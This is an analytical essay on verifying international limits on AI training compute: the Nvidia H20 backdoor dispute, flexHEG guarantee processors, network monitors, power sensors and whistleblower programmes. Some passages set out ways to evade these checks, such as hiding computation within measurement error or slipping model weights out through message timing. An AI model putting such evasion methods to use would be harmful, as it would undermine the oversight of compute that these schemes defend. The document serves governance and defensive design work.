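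Buyers had easy alternatives to the Clipper chip, but few companies can replace Nvidia's best chips, so an unpopular mechanism in those chips might still spread. China is the main exception, because its government can direct buyers to Huawei.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, the chip it had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal protections. The regulator gave two reasons for concern in a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking functions, and, according to the regulator, unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology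 for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. The quoted statement doesn't mention any test of an H20 or identify a specific flaw.

China summoned Nvidia about two weeks after the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume. Nvidia first replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

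Nvidia gave a longer answer in August. Its chief security officer, David Reber, published it in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The post was addressed to Washington as well as Beijing, since some American policymakers wanted the functions that China suspected the chips of having. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could misuse it. The post compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. Nvidia does not object to optional monitoring software that customers install knowingly.

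Outsiders can't easily confirm the denial. Nvidia does not publish its full chip designs, and proving that a complex chip has no hidden function is much harder than demonstrating one that exists. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, finds no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledged remotely disabling chips over an export violation. This suggests that the companies do not do so routinely, but it gives little indication of what a hidden function could do in a crisis.

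Nvidia has since moved closer to what American lawmakers wanted. Around December 2025 it was privately demonstrating location software, which it described as a way to monitor the health and inventory of a customer's chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, citing Reuters, reports that the software aroused suspicion in Beijing, although software experts thought location could be verified without weakening a chip's security. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* adds that analysts doubted whether Chinese authorities would let companies buy the newly permitted H200.

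On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool, by then called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some cloud companies outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The tool is still software, and nothing in these reports suggests that it can disable a chip. But for those cloud companies, it is no longer the kind of optional feature that Nvidia defended in 2025.

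The tool collects more than location data. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), drawing on The Register, lists power use, temperature, hardware status, system configuration and network delay. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that included power and temperature to distinguish training from other work. Data collected to find smuggled chips might therefore help Nvidia, or a government with access to its records, learn what customers are doing.

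### Locating, measuring and disabling

The Chinese regulator's statement put tracking and remote shutdown together, and much of the public argument does the same. They are separate functions with different risks:

| Function | What the chip sends | What the chip receives | Main risk to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A signed random number | The random number | Others learn roughly where the chip is and when it is online |
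| Usage report | Signed counts or other readings | A request | Others infer the size, timing or type of the work |
| Disabling | Possibly nothing | A command, or a permit that it needs to keep working | Others stop the work |

A chip can stop working without a remote command, for example when nobody renews its offline licence or when a tamper sensor disables it after someone opens the case. The design proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) would keep the tamper response completely separate from the processor that communicates with the outside, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

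Designers can also combine location checks with locking, so that a chip locks itself whenever it cannot reach a nearby landmark server. Whoever ran the servers could then stop all the chips in a region by switching off the servers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that this design would at least prevent the operator from singling out one owner's chips.

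Firmware updates make the separation less certain. A manufacturer could sell a chip that only answered location queries and later add a function that disables it, if the hardware allowed it. To judge the risk, a buyer needs to know what the current firmware does, who can approve updates, and whether the owner can refuse them.

### What the safeguards leave unsolved

The simplest safeguard is to exempt most hardware. Data-centre AI chips are a tiny share of all chips, so a rule could cover them and leave out phones, home computers and gaming cards. O'Gara and colleagues suggest monitoring only where the possible harm is so great that no later punishment would be enough. These limits would keep the mechanism out of people's own devices, but it could still affect their privacy, because a question typed into a chatbot on a phone usually goes to a data-centre chip. The exemptions might also shrink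 if developers learned to train dangerous models on cheaper hardware.

Another safeguard is for the hardware to disclose as little as possible. A group of chips could add up its operations and report only that the total was below a limit. For location checks, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could time the landmark's replies itself, possibly without identifying itself, and report only that it was in a permitted area. These answers can still reveal a lot if the verifier chooses the questions. A verifier that could change the limit each time could use ten yes-or-no answers to narrow a total to one of 1,024 ranges, so the parties would have to fix the limits in advance.

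The chip also has to be able to check the claim automatically. It can compare two numbers, but it can't test whether a model is "safe" without a precise definition. Where a person has to judge, Petrie and colleagues propose letting the verifier's representative read the records in a controlled room and take away only what they can remember. This would prevent bulk copying, but an expert could still remember an important idea.

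O'Gara and colleagues say the owner should ideally know about and consent to every disclosure. A chip could hold its signed report until the owner reads and releases it. This would prevent secret collection, but the owner may have little choice about releasing the report. A government could make reporting a legal duty, a supplier could make it a condition of sale, and a treaty partner would probably treat a refusal as evidence of cheating.

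Publishing the design would let owners and foreign experts look for hidden functions. Chip companies worry that this would expose their intellectual property or help attackers, so O'Gara and colleagues would publish only the mechanism's design and keep the rest of the chip secret. Even then, experts may be unable to tell whether an odd feature is a deliberate weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions long-standing suspicions that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Early critics of DES, which dates from the 1970s, correctly said that its key was too short. They also suspected that the published tables at its core hid a weakness, and researchers did not learn until the 1990s that the tables made DES stronger against an attack that was secret when it was designed.

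Laws can define who may see the data and what officials may do with it. O'Gara and colleagues recommend judicial review, whistleblower protection, public reporting and a review of the rules at least once a year, and they also suggest constitutional limits. These safeguards would help citizens of a country with independent courts, but a foreign government would be unlikely to rely on American courts to protect its data centres from American agencies.

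A chip could accept only updates signed by several parties, so that no one party could change the rules alone. If an update needed k of n votes, a state would need n − k + 1 votes to block it alone. With ten votes and a requirement of seven, that is four votes. Major powers would probably insist on enough votes for a veto, since the others could otherwise approve a rule aimed at them. But more vetoes would also make it harder to respond to a new danger.

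### How flexHEG would work

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are an attempt to combine most of these safeguards in one design. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where he worked, commissioned the three-part study published in 2025. The study starts from the lack of a neutral inspector that every major power would trust with its secrets, and proposes instead using a device that both sides could examine.

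A flexHEG device would work in six steps:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a protective enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called the guarantee processor.
2. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt, sign or block it.
3. During training, the guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to each intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. Processors on other devices add their own contributions.
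4. At the end, the processors combine the receipts into a simple claim. If three groups of chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 operations, the total would be 9 × 10^24, but the verifier might learn only that it was below 10^25.
5. If the parties want enforcement as well, the guarantee processor checks the rules locally and blocks an operation that would take the model over the limit.
6. An agreed group of states signs each change to the rules. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its keys and can also destroy the AI chip.

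The receipts have to track computation across devices without counting any of it twice. They also have to reveal computation hidden in the inputs. For example, a developer could train a large model elsewhere and bring in its outputs as ordinary training data. Petrie and colleagues consider such problems "likely solvable", but don't claim to have solved them.

#### From automatic rules to verification

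Dalrymple's original vision offered much stronger privacy. Each chip would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, without sending information to any authority, so nobody would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so no later update could make the chip send out information about its owner.

While writing the 2025 study, Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't detect a user's intentions. If someone searches a program for security flaws, the computation may look the same whether they mean to repair the flaws or exploit them. The first devices would also need occasional inspections, so someone would have to keep a register of owners and locations. To ban future backdoors, engineers would have to define "backdoor" precisely enough for permanent firmware to identify one.

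The paper therefore treats enforcement as optional. It suggests that the best way to keep the spirit of the original idea is probably to use the devices only for verification, perhaps with commitments that owners accept voluntarily, without forcing updates. That would remove the threat of a remote shutdown, but owners could then leave known security flaws unpatched.

Forced updates make it hard to decide who can keep the chips running. If each set of rules expires after three months and the states can't agree on the next set, every device locks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests letting some of the states extend the old rules. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If there are three states and an extension needs two signatures, any two could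 threaten to shut down the third.

#### State of development

In 2024 Petrie and colleagues described work on a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers, not as a secure product. According to the 2025 study, the full design would probably take several years, but early versions could use a modified network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, protected by locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors.

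The case for developing flexHEG early is that states may want it suddenly, after an accident or a military scare, when there is no time to build it. Its proponents argue that governments frightened enough to want flexHEG would impose some form of oversight anyway, and that flexHEG would be less intrusive than the alternatives. This is plausible if the device works as intended. But if it had a hidden flaw, governments might rely on it and neglect cruder checks that would have caught a violation.

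### Who checks the factory?

A public design shows what a chip should contain, but a factory could make a chip that differs from it. A rival state would therefore have to trust or closely watch the plants that produced the guarantee processors and enclosures.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that representatives of each bloc stay on site and that machines make only the approved design unless an international official authorises a change. Independent laboratories would test every processor, and officials would assign finished devices to customers at random so that a saboteur could not direct a bad batch to a chosen buyer. The laboratories would also test about one device in 1,000 much more thoroughly, and examine some of these under a microscope to compare their circuits with the design.

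If a saboteur altered n devices and the laboratories sampled a share p, the chance of picking at least one altered device would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. With one in 1,000 sampled, the results are:

| Altered devices | Chance of sampling at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

The sampling would probably expose sabotage on the scale needed for a large secret training run. It would usually miss a small batch of compromised devices, and just one might be enough to steal a model's weights.

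Two rival blocs could instead each make a guarantee processor and require their outputs to match. A backdoor in one would then achieve little unless the other had the same flaw. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, or several nested enclosures. In the study's example, this might raise overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

Even two guarantee processors that worked as intended could not rule out sabotage inside the AI chip itself. They could block a suspicious message from outside, but a hidden timer could stop the chip on a certain date without any message. A buyer worried about that would need oversight of the AI chip's production too.

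### Would states accept it?

The flexHEG study uses a simple model to ask whether two rival powers would keep an agreement. It gives a value of 1 to continued cooperation and a value of V to winning an AI race, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe counts as 0. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe, neither side gains by breaking it as long as

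V × (1 − p) × w < 1

| Value of winning (V) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Agreement holds if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Fast detection helps keep w close to 50 per cent, because the other side can respond before the side that cheats gains a large lead. But verification can't make the agreement hold in the last row, where a side would benefit from breaking it even with an equal chance of winning. The model also treats the two sides as identical, and a government that was behind, or doubted the danger, might calculate differently. The model is more useful for showing what verification can contribute than for predicting what the US or Chinese government would do.

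The study also argues that verification alone may be more stable than automatic enforcement. If chips only report, a state that discovers cheating can immediately use its own chips without limits. If chips also enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to bypass the rules could keep its rival restricted by refusing to sign an update. Many governments would also see enforcement as a threat to their sovereignty. For both reasons, they seem more likely to accept meters and signed reports than chips that others can stop.

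In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. They could use it to discuss such checks, but it does not commit either side to installing them. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter calls for tools to pace AI development, and any agreement to slow down would need a way for each side to confirm that the other was slowing down too. A government could support that aim and still refuse to put a foreign security processor in its own data centres.

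Whether states accept chip-based verification may depend as much on reciprocity as on the technology. Nvidia's location requirement applies to customers outside the United States, and the Chip Security Act would cover only exported chips. Beijing sees these as American checks on other countries, and its regulator cited US lawmakers' proposals as a reason to distrust Nvidia's H20 chip. Wider use of these checks could improve the technology but make China less willing to accept it later.

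A joint trial would require less of both governments, because neither would have to change the chips in its existing data centres or give the other any power to stop them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that even a few prototypes could support internationally verifiable tests of AI models. The two countries could build the prototypes together, take some apart to check them against the design, and use the rest to test a model without revealing its weights.

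## Chips already in use, and checks made from outside the chip

Most of the designs described so far would protect chips that nobody has built yet. O'Gara and colleagues warn that significant changes to an AI chip's design could take several years to reach production, while manufacturers sell growing numbers of chips without the mechanisms. They therefore see particular value in methods that work on existing chips. Other researchers would rely less on the chip and check it from outside, using separate devices, inspectors and informants.

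### The installed stock

The best public estimates of the stock of AI chips come from Epoch AI, which adds up sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Since chips differ in speed, it converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit operations. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months. These figures are rough, and in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* the upper end of a typical 90 per cent confidence interval is about twice the lower end.

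Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. According to its *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. There appears to be no published total for late 2026, but these figures allow a rough extrapolation. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, about 13 million of that was added during the year. Sales 2.5 times as large would add about 33 million in 2026, for a total of about 53 million.

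#### How long old chips matter

Suppose that from some date every new chip has a verification mechanism. If the stock grows by a factor g each year, chips without the mechanism make up 1/g^t of it after t years, before any retirements:

| Years after the change | Stock doubles yearly | Stock triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 11% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.7% |

These are shares of computing power. Old chips would make up a larger share of the number of chips, because new ones are faster.

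Retirements would make little difference at first. Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years. If the stock had also doubled every year before the change, half of the old capacity would be less than a year old when the change took effect, and another quarter would be between one and two years old. If each chip lasted five years, three quarters of the old capacity would still be running three years after the change.

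The design time matters more. If the modified chips took three years to arrive and the stock doubled every year until then, the unmodified stock would grow eightfold, from 53 million to about 420 million H100-equivalents. Its share would not fall to an eighth of the total until six years from now. Even a small share could be enough to break an agreement, because the 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier needs 32,000 H100s, less than 0.2 per cent of the capacity sold by the end of 2025.

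Existing chips are easier to modify because their ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An American programme could therefore cover most of the stock by dealing with these five companies. It would probably not cover chips in China, which has received about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, counting chips made there.

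### Firmware, added devices or new silicon

A verification mechanism can reach a data centre in three ways:

| Route | Likely delay | Security | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Perhaps a year | Limited by flaws in the existing chip | Chipmaker and owner |
| Device added to existing servers | Several months at the earliest | Designers can put security first, but the device observes the chip only from outside | Owner, and sometimes the makers of network equipment |
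| New silicon | Several years, plus the time to replace old chips | Potentially the strongest | Chip designer, factory and buyers |

The firmware figure is Petrie's estimate for offline licences on chips with suitable security features. The estimate for added devices comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

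Firmware is attractive because the chipmaker can send the same update to every chip of a given model. But an update cannot fix a flaw in the circuits or in start-up code that the factory writes permanently into the chip. If such a flaw made the mechanism useless, the owner would have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

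New chip models take over sales quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the B300 accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue in January 2026, while the H100's share had fallen below 10 per cent. Once a new model included a mechanism, most new Nvidia chips could have it within a year or two. Most of the delay would come from the design work beforehand and from the chips already sold.

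### Trusting the chip less

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips, or of the next generation, will withstand a determined state. Chip companies compete on speed, and better security can slow a chip or delay its release. Security specialists told them that a separate module for security functions would help, but Nvidia's GPUs use a processor with broader duties. Similar technologies have a poor record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies.

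A chip that checks its own work also makes security depend on the most complicated part of the data centre. Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. A separate device can be much simpler. They point out that it often needs no advanced manufacturing process, so rival states could make it together in an older factory.

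The device would need much the same safeguards as a flexHEG processor, such as a published design, seals and random teardowns. Baker and colleagues would also scan every device and let the owner physically limit how much data it sends out. These precautions are difficult, but more realistic for a power meter than for an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors.

### Six layers of verification

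Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify an agreement on large-scale AI. They drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, and considered only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of the code, data and models the chip used | Owners may be able to defeat existing features |
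| Network monitors | Samples of the data that passes between chips, servers or racks | The most complete version needs redesigned equipment beside the chip |
| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | Limited precision |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Violators may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Employees' answers to inspectors | Employees may lie successfully |
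| National intelligence | Findings from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

A verifier has to establish four things: that declared work took place as described, that the declared models meet the rules, that known data centres are not being used for other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could establish all four. This is ambitious for the technical layers, because a network monitor cannot detect work in a data centre that inspectors have never found. To address this, Baker and colleagues would add tracking of chips from the factory onwards, or servers that do not run without permission.

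#### What sensors can miss

Sensors would reveal undeclared work indirectly. The declared work might run more slowly than expected, or the chips might draw more power than that work requires, or draw it in a different pattern. The verifier would check for these differences by comparing the sensor readings with a model of the declared work's expected speed and power use.

In a large data centre, a small measurement error can hide a lot of computing. If a verifier could account for a cluster's operations only to within 5 per cent, the owner of 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, those 5,000 chips would take 579 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only 58 days for one of 10^25. For a company with 1.7 million chips, 5 per cent is 85,000 chips, which could finish the larger run in 34 days. Baker and colleagues therefore expect outside devices to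 work best early in an agreement, before better training methods reduce the compute needed for dangerous models.

#### What employees can reveal

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start soonest. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. These figures leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

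Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 287 people, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.99^287, or 94 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. A state could choose those 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely, which would reduce the chance further. Automation could also reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

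Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's claims so that they can recognise false ones. Employees could report these in regular private meetings with the verifier, and rewards could encourage them to do so. The rules would have to limit what employees could disclose, because a programme that exposed trade secrets would lose developers' support.

People can also expose attacks on the technical layers. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip design, since it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. To insert a hidden function, a state would have to keep all those employees quiet or bypass the process.

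### A network monitor and a shared data centre

Harack and colleagues describe how a developer could prove what its computers had done without showing its data to the verifier. One version combines monitors in the developer's network with a second data centre, which both sides inspect and help to secure:

1. Inspectors check the developer's data centre and confirm that it has no hidden equipment or connections. Monitors go in at agreed points in the network.
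2. The monitors record the traffic. The developer keeps the recording, while the verifier receives only hashes of it.
3. The developer later sends the recording, encrypted, to the shared data centre.
4. Computers there calculate the hashes again. If they match, the developer has supplied the original data.
5. Agreed programs test the data against the rules. The verifier learns the result, and the shared data centre deletes the data.

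The tests could include re-running random samples of the declared work, which Baker and colleagues propose doing on small trusted clusters. If the developer had declared inference but the recording contained updates from a training run, the re-run would not reproduce the recorded traffic.

The developer might want to wait months before submitting its recordings, so that any leak would reveal only old secrets. The verifier would want them quickly, because a long delay could let the developer finish a forbidden model before anyone noticed. If the shared data centre stood on one party's territory, that party could seize it when leaving the agreement, so Harack and colleagues suggest putting it in a neutral country or using several sites.

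#### Where to put the monitors

The easiest place to monitor is where the data centre connects to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes monitoring there for data centres that answer customers' queries. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier could process at most about 49 million tokens a second with the largest Llama 3.1 model. At four bytes per token, this is about 1.6 Gbit/s of text, or 17 terabytes a day. Actual traffic would be higher because services that send answers piece by piece add a lot of other data, but recording it should be manageable.

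A monitor at this point would make it harder to get a trained model out of the building, though it would not directly detect a secret training run inside. An owner might still hide the weights in ordinary traffic, for example by slightly changing the timing of messages. If 0.1 per cent of the 1.6 Gbit/s could carry hidden data, 810 gigabytes of weights would take 48 days to leave, or five days at 1 per cent. Someone could also carry out a disk, so guards would still have to search people and equipment.

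Monitors inside the cluster could detect the training itself, but they would have to handle much more data. In the earlier example, two groups of chips exchanged 640 Gbit/s with each other, and traffic within each group was heavier. Harack and colleagues consider it impractical to record every connection between chips, so they suggest monitoring only traffic into and out of each pod. The network monitor would then miss work that stayed within one pod, although sensors might detect it.

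Each side could supply its own monitor, as with flexHEG's paired processors, and a third country could add another. Any difference between the monitors' hashes would trigger an alarm. Only the developer's device would keep a readable copy.

AI agents that use the internet are harder to verify because they can bring in data or send it out through the websites they visit. Harack and colleagues concede that their scheme can't verify such work on its own, and these agents are a fast-growing part of AI use.

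#### Military data centres

Military data centres pose an extra problem because their locations may be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest building small ones in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container and seal it, and the owner could then move it anywhere. Its sensors would keep reporting whether anyone had opened it, through a network that hid where the reports came from.

Even this might reveal the location. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, then work out where each container was from the time its sensors registered the event. Shielding and less precise sensors would help. Harack and colleagues call the idea "highly speculative", and a military would have good reason to be cautious about it.

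### Estimates of readiness

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort (elsewhere they say "a few years"). Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months, whereas new functions on chips would take several years to spread through the chips in use.

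Baker and colleagues give no estimate in years, but they consider the personnel layers closest to ready. In early 2025 they found that little or no work was being done on most of the specific technical problems they listed. They recommend building prototypes and running pilots, then having leading experts attack the designs, and only then starting mass production.

The estimate of several months seems plausible for a first set of simple devices but optimistic for a complete scheme. Harack and colleagues acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and time needed to install network monitors at scale. Baker and colleagues think precise checks might require a separate sensor or monitor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Installing one per rack would be much easier, since a cluster of 100,000 chips in racks of 72 would need only about 1,400, but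 the errors would be larger.

### Prototypes, tests and funding

Researchers have tested several parts of these schemes separately. Gargiulo and Kulp's work on GPU current supports using sensors. Kimpson has since taken similar measurements on an H200 with equipment from Amodo Design, which offers researchers GPUs already fitted with sensors. Cankaya repeated inference exactly, which supports checking samples in a trusted cluster. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing confidential material.

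These results make the components more credible, but they come from small or cooperative settings. There appears to be no public test of a complete scheme in a large data centre whose owner was trying to cheat.

Much of the known funding is philanthropic. Baker and colleagues report that the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced a call for proposals worth $2 million to $10 million. Longview also helped fund the centre that produced Baker and colleagues' report. The two amounts total at most $14.1 million, about 0.003 per cent of the nearly $500 billion that Deloitte expects AI chips to bring in during 2026.

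Longview wanted designs and prototypes that could be in use within one to five years. It gave priority to firmware updates and devices that fit existing chips, to strong protection against tampering, and to methods that keep private information on the site. Its requests included:

- a location check accurate to about 100 to 500 kilometres, without the existing prototype's reliance on the server's main processor;
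- offline licences that work on current Nvidia hardware;
- sensors that distinguish training from inference;
- enclosures that fit leading Nvidia GPUs with little loss of performance;
- attacks on both existing security features and new mechanisms.

Longview also considered a separate grant of $2 million to $10 million for a new organisation to produce working flexHEG devices within two to three years. That would be fast for a design that Longview says needs "many person-years" of development.

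Longview expects hardware mechanisms to be most useful against adversaries that are willing to cheat but afraid of being caught. It believes that verifiers can check ordinary companies without these mechanisms, and that an openly hostile state would probably defeat them. If this is right, cheap devices with frequent inspections are a better investment than a long search for a perfect enclosure.

### Inside or outside the chip

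The strongest argument for mechanisms on the chip is that they can observe the computation directly. A device outside the chip has to infer it from traffic or power use, which can be misread or disguised. Mechanisms on the chip are also hard to replace for export controls, because they stay with the chip when someone sells or smuggles it. If a server is smuggled from a Malaysian data centre to China, the data centre's power meter stays behind, and the smuggler won't let inspectors install another.

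An agreement between rival states is different, because each would have to admit inspectors to its declared data centres anyway. Devices outside the chip could cover chips already there, including Chinese ones, without asking Nvidia or Huawei to reveal their designs. Each side could also examine these devices much more thoroughly than it could the other's chips. The case for starting outside the chip is therefore stronger here, even though the first checks would be less precise and hidden data centres would still require intelligence work and control of the chip supply.

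The two approaches can also support each other. Harack and colleagues propose using confidential computing on newer chips alongside network monitors. To falsify the record, an owner would then have to defeat two systems with separate roots of trust and make their reports agree.

Baker and colleagues suggest a similar combination for offline licences. Each state would choose a few of its own chips to issue licences to the rest, and the other state would monitor every message to and from these licensing chips. A hidden cluster could not then get licences unnoticed, but neither state could shut down the other's computers by refusing to sign licences. Each state could keep spare licensing chips in a secure place to guard against sabotage.
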